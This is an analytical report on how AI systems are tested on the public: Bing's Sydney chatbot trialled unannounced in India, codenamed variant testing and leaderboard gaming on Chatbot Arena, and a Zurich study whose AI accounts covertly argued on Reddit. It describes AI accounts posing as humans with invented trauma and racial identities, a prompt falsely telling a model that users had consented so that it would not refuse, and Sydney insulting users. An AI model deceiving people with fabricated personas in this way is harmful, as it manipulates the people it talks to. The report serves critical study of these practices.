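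What reviewers are given to examine also matters. Bing's chatbot combined a model with web search and a "metaprompt", Microsoft (2023)'s term for the standing instructions that guide the system's behaviour. OpenAI did have outsiders examine early versions of GPT-4. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things* (2023) recounts that they included specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. These specialists wanted to know whether the model would help someone build a weapon, and they could have answered that question thoroughly without seeing how the model behaved inside Bing.

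Microsoft reviewed the chatbot before February, but this did not prevent the affair. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said that its researchers, policy experts and engineers had studied the potential harms and built new ways to measure them. Microsoft also launched the chatbot despite a warning from OpenAI about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

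So the joint board might have approved the test in India without changing how Sydney treated Gupta. An approval process could still have helped by making a particular person responsible for collecting complaints from the test and deciding whether they were bad enough to delay the next stage.

### Whether a small rollout is itself a safety measure

Critics wanted Microsoft to do more testing before involving the public. In response, Yusuf Mehdi, who ran the company's consumer marketing, told Axios in February 2023 that "you can't build the perfect product in a lab". In his view, a small early rollout protects people because a few users encounter the faults and the company fixes them before millions are exposed. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights disagrees in *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which quotes Mehdi and recommends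 that companies keep planned products in the lab until they have fully tested them and made them safe.

Simple arithmetic supports him, at least for rare faults. Suppose one ordinary conversation in 1,000 goes badly wrong. A reviewer who holds 50 such conversations has about a 5% chance of seeing the fault, while a rollout with 3,000 has about a 95% chance of exposing it at least once. Reviewers can improve their odds by deliberately provoking the chatbot. If provocation works one time in ten, 50 attempts will almost certainly expose the fault. But reviewers have to think of the right provocation, and Microsoft hadn't anticipated that people would chat with a search engine for fun.

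The company learns about a bad conversation only if somebody reports it and somebody else reads the report. If one affected user in 100 complains where the right staff will see it, the chance that the company hears of even one case among 3,000 conversations falls to about 3%. It would need some 300,000 conversations to get back to 95%. These figures are invented, but they show why Parakhin's year without complaints was weak evidence. Users had little reason to think that anyone wanted their reports, and when Gupta made one anyway, it went to a representative who didn't recognise the product.

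The announced preview worked much better as a safety measure. Microsoft opened it to a limited group on 7 February, and within about ten days the company had identified long sessions as a cause of the trouble and capped conversations at five turns. The comparison is imperfect because the preview drew more attention than the tests in India, and many of its users were journalists and enthusiasts trying to break the chatbot. But a company gets that kind of help only from people who know there is something to test, and a user who is repeatedly insulted during an unannounced test may simply close the window.

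Companies also need measures that can detect rare but serious failures. After the first week, Microsoft reported that 71% of early users had given the AI-powered answers a thumbs up, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing's ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*. This kind of average is useful for judging search results, but it would hardly change if one user in 10,000 received threats.

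A small rollout limits harm only when the harm grows with the number of users. For example, a test with a hundredth of the users will produce roughly a hundredth of the insults. But if a chatbot gives advice on building a weapon, a single user with bad intentions may be enough to cause harm, and a public test can't screen for intentions. Specialists have to test for that kind of danger before the public uses the model.

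The test also raises the question of who carries the risk. O'Brien, who writes about technology and knew that the chatbot couldn't think or feel, still found its hostility unsettling. Gupta had met similar hostility three months earlier, with no warning and no press coverage to explain it. If Microsoft wanted Indian users to find the faults on everyone else's behalf, it could have told them. Telling them the chatbot was experimental would not have spoiled the test, because Microsoft wasn't comparing brands or trying to pass the system off as human.

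Mehdi is probably right that no laboratory would have found every problem, and no chatbot could be "fully tested." His argument supports an announced rollout after a review, but it doesn't justify skipping the review or not telling users about the test.

### Whether current rules would cover an anonymous preview

OpenAI has since rewritten its safety rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company admitted in August 2026 that its rules were out of date, after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cybersecurity tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* required a review before a model moves from research to use by the company's staff, and before it moves from there to release.

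The same ambiguity arose in the dispute over India. A developer could take "release" to mean a launch under the model's real name, with a price and an announcement. A codenamed preview would then fall between internal testing and release, since the users are not staff and the model is not officially out. It makes more sense to count the preview as a release, because the model has the same capabilities under a codename and the public can use them.

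OpenAI's rules are also spread over more than one document. OpenAI (2026) describes its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks. In May 2026, the company published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the newer document depends on legal thresholds for computing power, while the Preparedness Framework doesn't and may define catastrophic risk differently. A small model under a codename could therefore fall outside one framework and inside the other. The laws also have their own definitions of deployment, which a company can't change by calling a model a preview.

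Even with a strict reading of "release", frameworks of this kind would leave an important gap for a case like Sydney, because they mainly address catastrophes, and a chatbot telling a user she is doomed is not a catastrophe. Microsoft's ordinary product rules are more relevant. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes an impact assessment in which teams consider "unsupported uses", meaning foreseeable uses that they did not design or evaluate the system for. Chatting to a search engine for entertainment would be an obvious example. Teams must also notify Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI about sensitive uses, such as those that could affect people's physical safety or human rights. That duty depends on how the system might affect people, not on whether a test counts as a launch.

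Other developers that test under codenames, as Google did with Nano Banana and Z.ai with Ox Alpha, face the same question. The simplest rule would require the review before anyone outside the company can use the model, whatever the company calls the test. The review should also cover the product people will use, since GPT-4's specialist reviewers could assess the model well without ever testing Sydney.

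## Unnamed models on Chatbot Arena

People go to Chatbot Arena to test models, and they know the site hides the models' names until they vote, whereas Bing's users in India had little reason to think they were testing anything. The main dispute over the site is how developers use the votes. A company can enter many variants under codenames, see how each one performs and publish only the score it likes best.

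Researchers from UC Berkeley and a group called LMSYS launched Chatbot Arena in 2023. It became a company, LMArena, in 2025 and shortened its name to Arena in 2026.

### From a vote to a score

In a battle, a visitor types a prompt, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how the visitor can keep chatting before choosing A or B, declaring a tie or rejecting both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. If a model is unreleased, the visitor sees only its codename and still doesn't know who made it.

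Simply counting wins would be unfair to models that happened to meet strong opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each model a strength, π, and takes the chance that model A beats model B to be

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A + \pi_B}$$

A model twice as strong as its opponent should win two battles out of three. Arena estimates the strengths that best fit all the votes and puts them on a scale like that of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. On this scale, a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of battles, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. Someone using two models 20 points apart would probably not notice the difference, but 20 points can move a model several places on the leaderboard.

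The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as a chain of other battles connects them. It also assumes that the votes for each model are a fair sample of how people judge it. A developer breaks this assumption by testing many variants and publishing the best score, because that score is probably partly due to luck.

### How codenamed tests became routine

LMSYS published its first policy on unreleased models in March 2024. Under the May 2024 version, LMSYS would add a model with an anonymous label and keep it on the site until its rating settled or the developer withdrew it. LMSYS would then give the developer the rating privately, with a sample of up to 20% of the votes, and remove the model.

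Many people first noticed the practice in late April 2024, when a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared on the site without a maker's name. GPT-2 was an OpenAI model from 2019, and the new model was far better, so users guessed that OpenAI was testing a successor to GPT-4. Sam Altman encouraged the speculation by posting that he had a soft spot for gpt2. On 30 April, Willison (2024) quoted LMSYS's rule that developers "can test their unreleased models anonymously". LMSYS soon took the model down, and two more with similar names appeared in May. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o a few days later, its staff confirmed that "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot" had been a version of it.

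The 2024 policy did not mention testing several versions of a model at once. In 2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* added that all developers could test multiple variants "subject to our system's constraints". The policy of 30 April 2026 keeps that permission.

Arena still tests a model under a codename, collects at least 1,000 votes, issues a private report and removes the model from the site. It also uses software to remove personal and sensitive details from conversation data, then gives the data to the developer to help improve its models. The text no longer includes the old 20% limit or any other figure in its place.

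A developer can withdraw an unreleased model early, but Arena does not stop a test of a public model once it has begun and always releases the score. A company that fears a poor result therefore has a good reason to test under a codename first.

Arena also limits how often unreleased models appear. Every battle must include at least one public model, and at least 20% of battles must be between public models only. Up to 80% of battles could therefore include an unreleased model. The actual share may be much lower, but Arena's policy doesn't include it.

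Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, another version of the policy, keeps these steps and the 20% floor. It adds that a model must be available worldwide before Arena lists it on the leaderboard.

### What voters know about the models and their data

Arena's *FAQ* tells voters that they may meet pre-release models under codenames in battles, that companies test many variations before choosing one, and that voting gives people "early access to frontier models still in development". This is a kind of general notice, and voters can also tell from the codename shown after the vote which battle involved an unreleased model. But they may never find out whose model it was. Arena adds a released model's score to the leaderboard under its official name, and the policy doesn't require anyone to connect that name to the old codename.

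Arena is less clear about what happens to voters' data. According to the FAQ, it removes identifying details from any conversations it publishes or shares with developers. But under its *Privacy Policy*, Arena may give developers users' content "and other personal information" to help them improve their products, and it does not necessarily control what they do with it. The policy refers users to each developer's privacy policy for details, but users cannot look that up when a model has only a codename.

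Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement*, from February 2026, requires users to accept that developers may not have to keep users' content confidential. Users also agree to comply with any extra requirements a developer sets, but they can't read those requirements if the developer is anonymous.

Arena's filtering may also protect less than it seems to. The policy describes it as a step before sharing data, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers gets each prompt as soon as it is sent to the model. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the 2025 paper on private testing at the site, reports that such developers can collect every prompt their models receive.

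LMArena used to make voters a stronger privacy promise. An earlier FAQ assured them that all prompts and votes were "anonymous and not connected to personally identifiable information", while the current one recommends leaving sensitive information out of conversations. This is good advice, but a voter who pastes in a letter from a relative or an email from a colleague still exposes someone who may never have heard of Arena.

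Since March 2026, some people have also entered battles without choosing to. Arena lets visitors talk directly to a model they pick by name, but it has turned 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly chosen models, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It began counting votes from these battles in May. The change helps with ranking because it brings in longer and harder prompts. But someone who chose a particular company's model, perhaps because they trust how it handles data, may have their conversation sent to two others. It is unclear from the changelog whether these can include codenamed models.

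### Llama 4 and the 27 variants

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and one of them, Maverick, took second place on the leaderboard. The ranked version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the one people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised this version to suit human preferences. LMArena published more than 2,000 battle results and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked far lower.

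Later that month, Shivalika Singh and 12 co-authors published *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Eight of the 13 worked at Cohere, a company that competes with Meta, Google and OpenAI and enters its own models on the site. They disclose this in the paper, and explain that they began the study after noticing that one of their models was getting few battles. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their reasoning carefully, but most of their claims rest on data and arithmetic that others can examine. (Arena has an interest as well. It lived on gifts in 2024 and now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks.)

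The researchers combined records of about two million battles with snapshots of the leaderboard, covering 243 models from 42 developers. They couldn't find unreleased models in these records because LMArena had removed those models before publishing the data. So between January and March 2025 they used a program to collect 5,864 battles on the site, at about 150 a day. The program asked the models "Who are you?" and voted for a tie to avoid disturbing the rankings. If a model kept naming the same company, the researchers attributed it to that company.

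The researchers counted 27 unreleased Meta models on the main leaderboard, with codenames such as "kronus", "jerky" and "unicorn-engine-4". They found another 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for models that read images. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard, and the researchers found none from any academic laboratory.

Asking a model who made it is not a reliable way to find out. Some of LMArena's own experimental systems gave answers that pointed to OpenAI or Google, and the researchers had to correct for this by hand. Llama's weights are also public, so another company could have entered a modified Llama that still named Meta as its maker. The evidence is much stronger for some models than for others, since kronus identified itself 73 times and unicorn-engine-4 only once. The count of 27 may not be exact, but it is probably close, because the timing just before Meta's launch is consistent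 with it and LMArena did not dispute it in its published reply.

The codenamed tests and the customised Maverick are separate problems. Meta could have tested 27 variants and released the winner to everyone, and the leaderboard would then at least have ranked a model people could use. Arena now requires written confirmation for named early releases and delists the model if the confirmation is false, which addresses the mismatch between ranked and released models fairly directly.

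### How much the best of 27 owes to luck

Suppose a company enters 27 variants that are all equally good. Their scores will still differ, because each depends on which people happened to vote and what they asked. Say that these random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 10 points, so that about two-thirds of the scores fall within 10 points of the variants' true score. The highest of the 27 scores will then be, on average, about two standard deviations, or 20 points, above the true score. If a rival enters only one equally good model, its score will on average equal the true score.

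The bonus grows quickly at first and then levels off. With the same errors, the best of three variants scores about 8 points too high, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 50 about 22. Ten points is a realistic error because a model that wins half its battles, with no ties, has an error of about that size after 1,200 votes, which is close to Arena's minimum.

The researchers made the same argument with a simulation of a family of variants whose scores averaged 1200. In one place they say that testing 10 variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. Testing more variants should raise the score more, so these figures can't come from the same assumptions.

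LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation had nothing to do with its site. The researchers had drawn scores from a bell curve whose width they chose, and the width determines the gain. This is a fair objection to the 100-point figure. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

That estimate fits the arithmetic above well. With 3,000 votes for each model, the error falls to about 5 or 6 points, depending on how many votes are ties. The best of 50 would then score 11 to 14 points too high. So the two sides mostly agree on how selection works but disagree on how many votes each variant gets and how much the variants differ. LMArena chose a generous number of votes, since the error would be nearly twice as large at the current minimum of 1,000.

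The researchers also tried it on the real site. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were the same. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary statistical noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can publish the higher of two noisy scores benefits from the noise. The experiment shows that ordinary noise can move a model past four others.

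In a more realistic trial, the researchers entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, each slightly better on different tests. The versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models ranked between them. Judging by the published intervals, the gap is about twice its standard error. Voters therefore probably preferred one version, though luck may have widened the gap.

Later audits help show how far small leads can be trusted. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examines how many hidden variants a developer could have tested before its published lead stopped being convincing. It mainly covers the Open LLM Leaderboard, where every model answers the same fixed questions. Variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong there, so testing many of them is less likely to produce a high score by luck than testing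 as many independent models. In the study, 27 related variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they were. On Arena, each variant gets different voters and prompts, so its errors should be closer to independent, and the 20-point estimate needs less downward adjustment.

Yang and Chen also compared 394 pairs of neighbouring models on that leaderboard. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was too small to be statistically convincing, even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) found a related problem, which is that the top-ranked model has probably been lucky as well as good. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two models shared first place with 79.2%, and Xu and colleagues estimated that this score was 0.9 percentage points too high. A developer that picks its luckiest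 variant and then ranks first benefits from luck in both selections.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing very few votes, chosen for their effect on the order, could change the top ranks on Chatbot Arena and similar sites. The paper also cites an experiment in which a few hundred rigged votes, among 1.7 million, shifted the top rankings. Codenames don't fully prevent rigging, because a developer knows which codename is its own and others can often work out which model wrote an answer.

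### What fresh votes correct

When a developer releases a model it has tested under a codename, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. This works well in the example of 27 equally good variants. The new votes' random errors are independent of the old ones, so a score based only on new votes would lose the whole 20-point bonus on average. If Arena combined old and new votes, the bonus would shrink more slowly. With 1,200 old votes, about 10 points would remain after 1,200 new votes and about 2 after 10,800.

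LMArena is therefore right that this bias fades as voting continues. Discarding the old votes would remove the bias at once, but Arena's policy does not promise this. The company has shown it can recalculate scores this way. In July 2026, it updated several of Claude Fable 5's scores to count only votes from 1 July onwards.

But real variants differ in quality. Suppose voters' true opinions of the 27 also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best score would then be about 28 points above the average. Half of that would be luck, which new votes would remove. The other 14 points would remain because voters do prefer that variant.

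LMArena regards this as a benefit because its site "helps providers identify their best models". It is a benefit if Arena's voters want what other users want. But a variant can gain votes by writing more attractively, and new voters from the same kind of audience will favor that style again. Arena tries to adjust its scores for some features of style, but Meta's experimental Maverick suggests how far a developer can still fit a model to these voters. Whether they can judge a model's safety is a separate question.

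New votes also arrive after the launch, when a company has already announced its ranking and journalists have reported it. A small "preliminary" label is unlikely to change many headlines, and it doesn't show how many variants the company tried. The company also keeps whatever it learned from the variants it dropped.

### Who gets the tests and the data

*The Leaderboard Illusion* accused LMArena of an "unstated policy" that let a few favoured companies test many variants. LMArena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024, and that any developer could enter as many models as the site had room for. It said that larger companies entered more models because they made more, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI.

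LMArena is right that it never hid the testing of unreleased models. But its 2024 policy did not include permission to test several at once, and LMArena promised in the same reply to state this explicitly in future. A small laboratory that read the 2024 policy could easily have assumed that it was allowed only one model at a time. The figures for Cohere are also weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers report that Cohere had tested nothing privately before this period and entered variants for their study.

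Developers get data as well as scores from these tests. The researchers estimated each company's share of the data from the number of battles its models appeared in. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%, and 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Each prompt goes to two models, so two companies can receive the same one. Entering more variants brings in more data. When the researchers increased their variants from one to three, their share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

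LMArena objected that the paper put the share for open models at only 8.8%, when the true figure was 40.9%. The smaller figure leaves out open-weight models such as Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Adding the 29.7% for those models to the 8.9% for other open models gives 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure. Including open-weight models makes the site look more balanced between open and closed models, but it doesn't help a university laboratory, because much of the data counted in the larger figure goes to large companies.

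Each company's share of the conversations depends partly on how often Arena shows its models. The researchers found that the most frequently shown models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. In a post introducing the company, LMArena explained that it shows new and top-rated models more often, to rate new ones quickly and to give visitors better answers. Since July 2025 it has given battles involving frequently shown models less weight in its scores. This makes the ranking fairer, but the companies behind those models still receive the extra conversations.

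To find out how much this data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on mixtures with different shares of Arena data. GPT-4o then chose between each copy's answers and those of a small Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the one whose training examples were 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the one with 70% won 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the same copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement did not carry over to that test.

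The paper describes the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied that the gain shows nothing about its own leaderboard, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts judged by an AI rather than by human voters. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with those on the site. But that correlation comes from models that were mostly not trained for the test, and it could weaken once developers start training for it. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps a model answer Arena's kind of prompt, but it doesn't measure how many points a large company would gain with human voters.

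The site's changing prompts offer some protection against this kind of training. LMArena wrote that about 70% of each month's prompts are fresh, and that planning for them is therefore "impossible". But the researchers found that 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. A developer can also learn what kinds of questions people ask and what kinds of answers they like without seeing exact repeats.

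### What Arena has changed

The researchers made five main recommendations. Arena has fully adopted one of them and part of another.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant, with no way to retract it | Not adopted: the developer gets the results privately and can withdraw a variant early |
| Set a public limit on variants, for example three at a time for each developer | Not adopted: developers can test multiple variants if the site has room |
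| Retire the same proportion of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Not adopted: Arena can retire models that are unavailable, outdated, or worse and dearer than others |
| Choose battles so as to reduce uncertainty in the ranking | Partly adopted: public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with exceptions, and Arena reweights the votes |
| List every retired model publicly | Adopted |

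The public list corrects a fault the researchers found. LMArena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models but had officially listed only 47 as retired. Retiring models can distort scores, because prompts change over time and a retired model keeps a rating based on an earlier mix. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5% between April 2023 and January 2025. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would not have benefited from this increase.

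LMArena proposed the preliminary label as an alternative to publishing every score. In its reply, it offered to label a model only if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes had come in. The rule it introduced in September 2025 is better in that it covers every model tested under a codename, but it requires only "enough" new votes. Arena's minimum for a rating is now 1,000 votes, whereas in 2025 LMArena said it waited for 2,000 before listing a model tested before release. Halving the votes increases the random error by about 40%, which also increases the advantage of picking the best variant.

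Checking has also become harder for outsiders. In 2025 LMArena committed to publishing all the votes behind the public leaderboard, with the models' identities, so that anyone could reproduce it. The 2026 policy mentions only "a fraction of the data". Arena's terms forbid automated visits to the site and extracting model names or identifiers, the methods the researchers used to count Meta's variants. Arena has good reasons for these rules, since the same methods help people rig votes. But anyone who wanted to repeat the count today would have to get Arena's permission or break its terms.

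Arena could make this less important by publishing, next to each score, how many variants the developer had tested. Yang and Chen recommend this, and also recommend recording whether the developer chose its variants before seeing any results. The record is needed because repeatedly adjusting a model in response to votes goes beyond picking the luckiest variant from a fixed set. Neither step would identify a model before its launch, so developers could keep using codenames and voters could still judge answers without knowing the brand.

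## The University of Zurich's undisclosed persuasion experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview to measure how well AI can change minds. The accounts joined arguments while posing as human members. The models were already public, apart from one version that the researchers had trained further themselves. Unlike voters on Chatbot Arena, who know that both answers in a battle come from AI models, forum members were not told that AI was involved.

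### A forum that rewards changed minds

On r/changemyview, which has about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply must challenge some part of the opinion. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta", after the Greek letter that stands for change in mathematics. Deltas are public, so a researcher can count them without surveying anyone. They are a rough measure of persuasion, because a poster may give one for a good point while keeping most of the original opinion, and nobody checks whether the change lasts.

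The forum bans undisclosed AI content and bots. In CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), the post that revealed the experiment to members, the moderators called the forum "a decidedly human space". They are open to research, though. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* quotes one of them as "very happy to provide data and aid to researchers", especially those who ask first.

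### How the experiment worked

The researchers described their method in an unsigned extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* Their software first screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, which the models might lack. It then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three kinds of reply, keeping the mix of topics and reading difficulty similar across the three.

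Generic and personalised replies came from a combination of OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For generic replies, the researchers gave these models only the post's title and text. For personalised replies, another model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation from their last 100 posts and comments, and the replying models could use these details in their argument. Community-style replies came from a copy of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on comments that had won deltas.

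Each time, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and a model picked the best in a knockout tournament. One of the accounts posted the winner after a random delay, typically about 15 minutes. The researchers reported that a team member reviewed every comment "to ensure no harmful or unethical content was published".

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers, when instructing the model to guess users' personal details, told it that the users "have provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", so it need not worry about ethics or privacy. The users had done neither, but the researchers may have feared that the model would otherwise refuse.

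### Invented lives

Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes another part of the planned instructions, which forbade "deception and lying about facts and real events" but allowed the model to "make up a persona" and describe the persona's past experiences. This distinction is hard to maintain, since anyone who claims to have lived through something is claiming that a real event happened.

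One account, flippitjiBBer, claimed to be a man who had been raped at 15 by a 22-year-old woman. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces that comment and others, including one from a supposed Black man criticising the Black Lives Matter movement and one from a supposed domestic violence shelter worker. Another account, markusruscht, invented a Hispanic wife and her relatives' immigration histories to argue about immigration.

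Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, examined 1,532 comments from the public archive and found first-person claims to an identity in 657 of them (42.9%). These ranged from mundane claims, such as having a job in technology, to claims about trauma or race. Nearly two-thirds of the comments appealed to personal experience. A language model labelled the comments, but the researchers checked 100 of its identity labels by hand and found no systematic errors. Earlier studies of the same forum found that most human counter-arguments contained no claim to authority of any kind. The contrast is suggestive, though the studies covered different discussions.

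The human check evidently let false identities through. It also let through an argument, which The Decoder found on one account, that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The researchers still maintained in a Reddit comment that "none of the comments advocate for harmful positions", as quoted in The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025).

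### From 137 deltas to an 18% success rate

The accounts posted 1,783 comments and won 137 deltas, according to The Decoder. That is 7.7%, or about one delta for every 13 comments. The rates in *Can AI Change Your View?* are mostly higher:

| Kind of reply | Share that won a delta | 95% interval | Multiple of the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 |
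| Community-style | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 |

The two sets of figures cover different comments. The researchers reported commenting on 1,061 posts during the evaluation, but they excluded 583 that later disappeared from the forum. The rates describe the remaining 478, or roughly 160 for each kind of reply if the groups were about equal. With groups of that size, the rates work out to about 70 deltas in total. The other 67 or so must have come from the excluded posts, from further comments in the same discussions or from comments outside the evaluation.

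The counts of comments also disagree, which makes it hard to be more exact. The moderators put the total at about 1,700. Jaidka and Ahmed examined 1,532 comments across 1,515 threads and five Reddit forums, so some of them were probably unrelated to the 1,061 posts.

The figures also provide little evidence that profiling people made the AI more persuasive. Personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones, but with groups of this size the true difference could be anything from about 7 points worse to 9 or 10 points better. Training a model on the forum's own winning comments seems to have made it less persuasive.

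### Whether the AI was three to six times better than people

The researchers reported success rates between three and six times the human baseline. The random assignment doesn't support this comparison, because it determined only which kind of AI reply a post received, not whether a person or an AI would answer. The comparison therefore depends on the assumption that people commented on similar posts in similar conditions.

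The missing posts are a serious weakness because they make up 55% of the total. People may be more likely to delete a post when the discussion goes badly, and moderators may remove one whose author refuses to engage. Such posts would tend to produce few deltas, so excluding them would raise the AI's success rate. If none of the discarded posts produced a delta, the AI's overall rate would fall from about 14.6% to 6.6%, or 2.4 times the baseline. At the other extreme, if all 137 deltas went to different posts among the 1,061, the rate would be 12.9%, or 4.8 times the baseline. It is unclear from the abstract whether the human baseline also excludes deleted posts. If it does, much of this problem goes away, but not all of it, since an AI's reply might itself affect whether someone deletes a post.

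The banned accounts' effect on the success rates is harder to judge. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reported that, according to the researchers, they started with 34 accounts and Reddit "shadow-banned" 21 of them within two weeks. A shadow-banned account can still read the forum, but other people can't see its comments. If the researchers counted hidden comments as failures, their success rates are too low. If they left them out, the rates apply only to comments that got past Reddit's filters. The remaining accounts together posted 10 to 15 comments a day, or only about 200 in two weeks at that pace, so the bans probably didn't change the success rates much.

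The researchers also concluded that AI accounts could "seamlessly blend into online communities". The abstract reports that users never raised concerns about AI authorship, but doesn't mention that Reddit had hidden most of the accounts. Silence in the comments is also weak evidence that nobody was suspicious, as at least one member was. Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator, recalled in Community Signal's *University of Zurich Researchers Conducted an AI Persuasion Experiment* that he had privately identified one account as a bot. He thought it was part of a foreign government's misinformation campaign and didn't report it.

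The baseline probably favours the AI too, because it includes direct human replies of every quality, even hasty ones, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. However, the researchers credited a human reply with a delta if one appeared anywhere in the discussion below it, which favours the humans. They also reported that their results held after they adjusted for how quickly each reply appeared.

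Their comparison with individual members is more convincing. The personalised replies had a higher success rate than 99% of members who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year, and 98% of experts, who also had at least 30 earlier deltas. Those experts are serious opponents. But it's unclear from the abstract whether the individual rates include replies deep in a discussion, where people may have been asking a question or agreeing with someone.

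Willison raised a different objection, which a better baseline wouldn't remove. Debaters who can invent a life story to suit the argument may do better than debaters who stick to their own, whether they are human or AI. Some human members surely lie too, but probably few invent a personal tragedy for every topic. The experiment gives decent evidence that this system won deltas more often than the typical human reply, but it doesn't show how much of the advantage came from better arguments and how much from false personal stories.

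### What the ethics committee approved

The researchers said the University of Zurich's ethics committee had approved their study, and they gave the moderators an approval number. The committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan in April 2024, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The study was one of four in a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate, and the only one that involved bots.

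The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules. The university told 404 Media that such assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding". According to The Atlantic, the committee had no power to reject a study.

The researchers could not follow the last piece of advice and still run the experiment, because r/changemyview bans undisclosed AI comments. A committee with the power to refuse would have had to choose between upholding that rule and approving the study, but this one could only advise. It left the conflict to the researchers, who went ahead and later cited the review in their defence.

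The plan also changed after the review. The moderators, who had seen the ethics documents, wrote that the committee had considered "values based arguments" and that the researchers later switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without consulting it again. The researchers had told the moderators that a provision for group applications lets a committee review several studies before their details are settled. If the moderators are right, no independent reviewer examined the practice of guessing users' ethnicity and politics from their old comments.

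The university later distanced itself from the study. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, it said that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and begun the experiment only afterwards, so the researchers were responsible. This fits awkwardly with the university's earlier response to the moderators' complaint, when its ethics commission said it had investigated carefully, had formally warned the principal investigator and considered the risks "minimal".

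### The objections and the defence

The researchers wrote to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after they had finished collecting data, and proposed to debrief the forum. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers "were rather surprised that we had such a negative reaction". The moderators told the forum's members about the experiment on 26 April, after more than a month of discussion and the complaint to the university.

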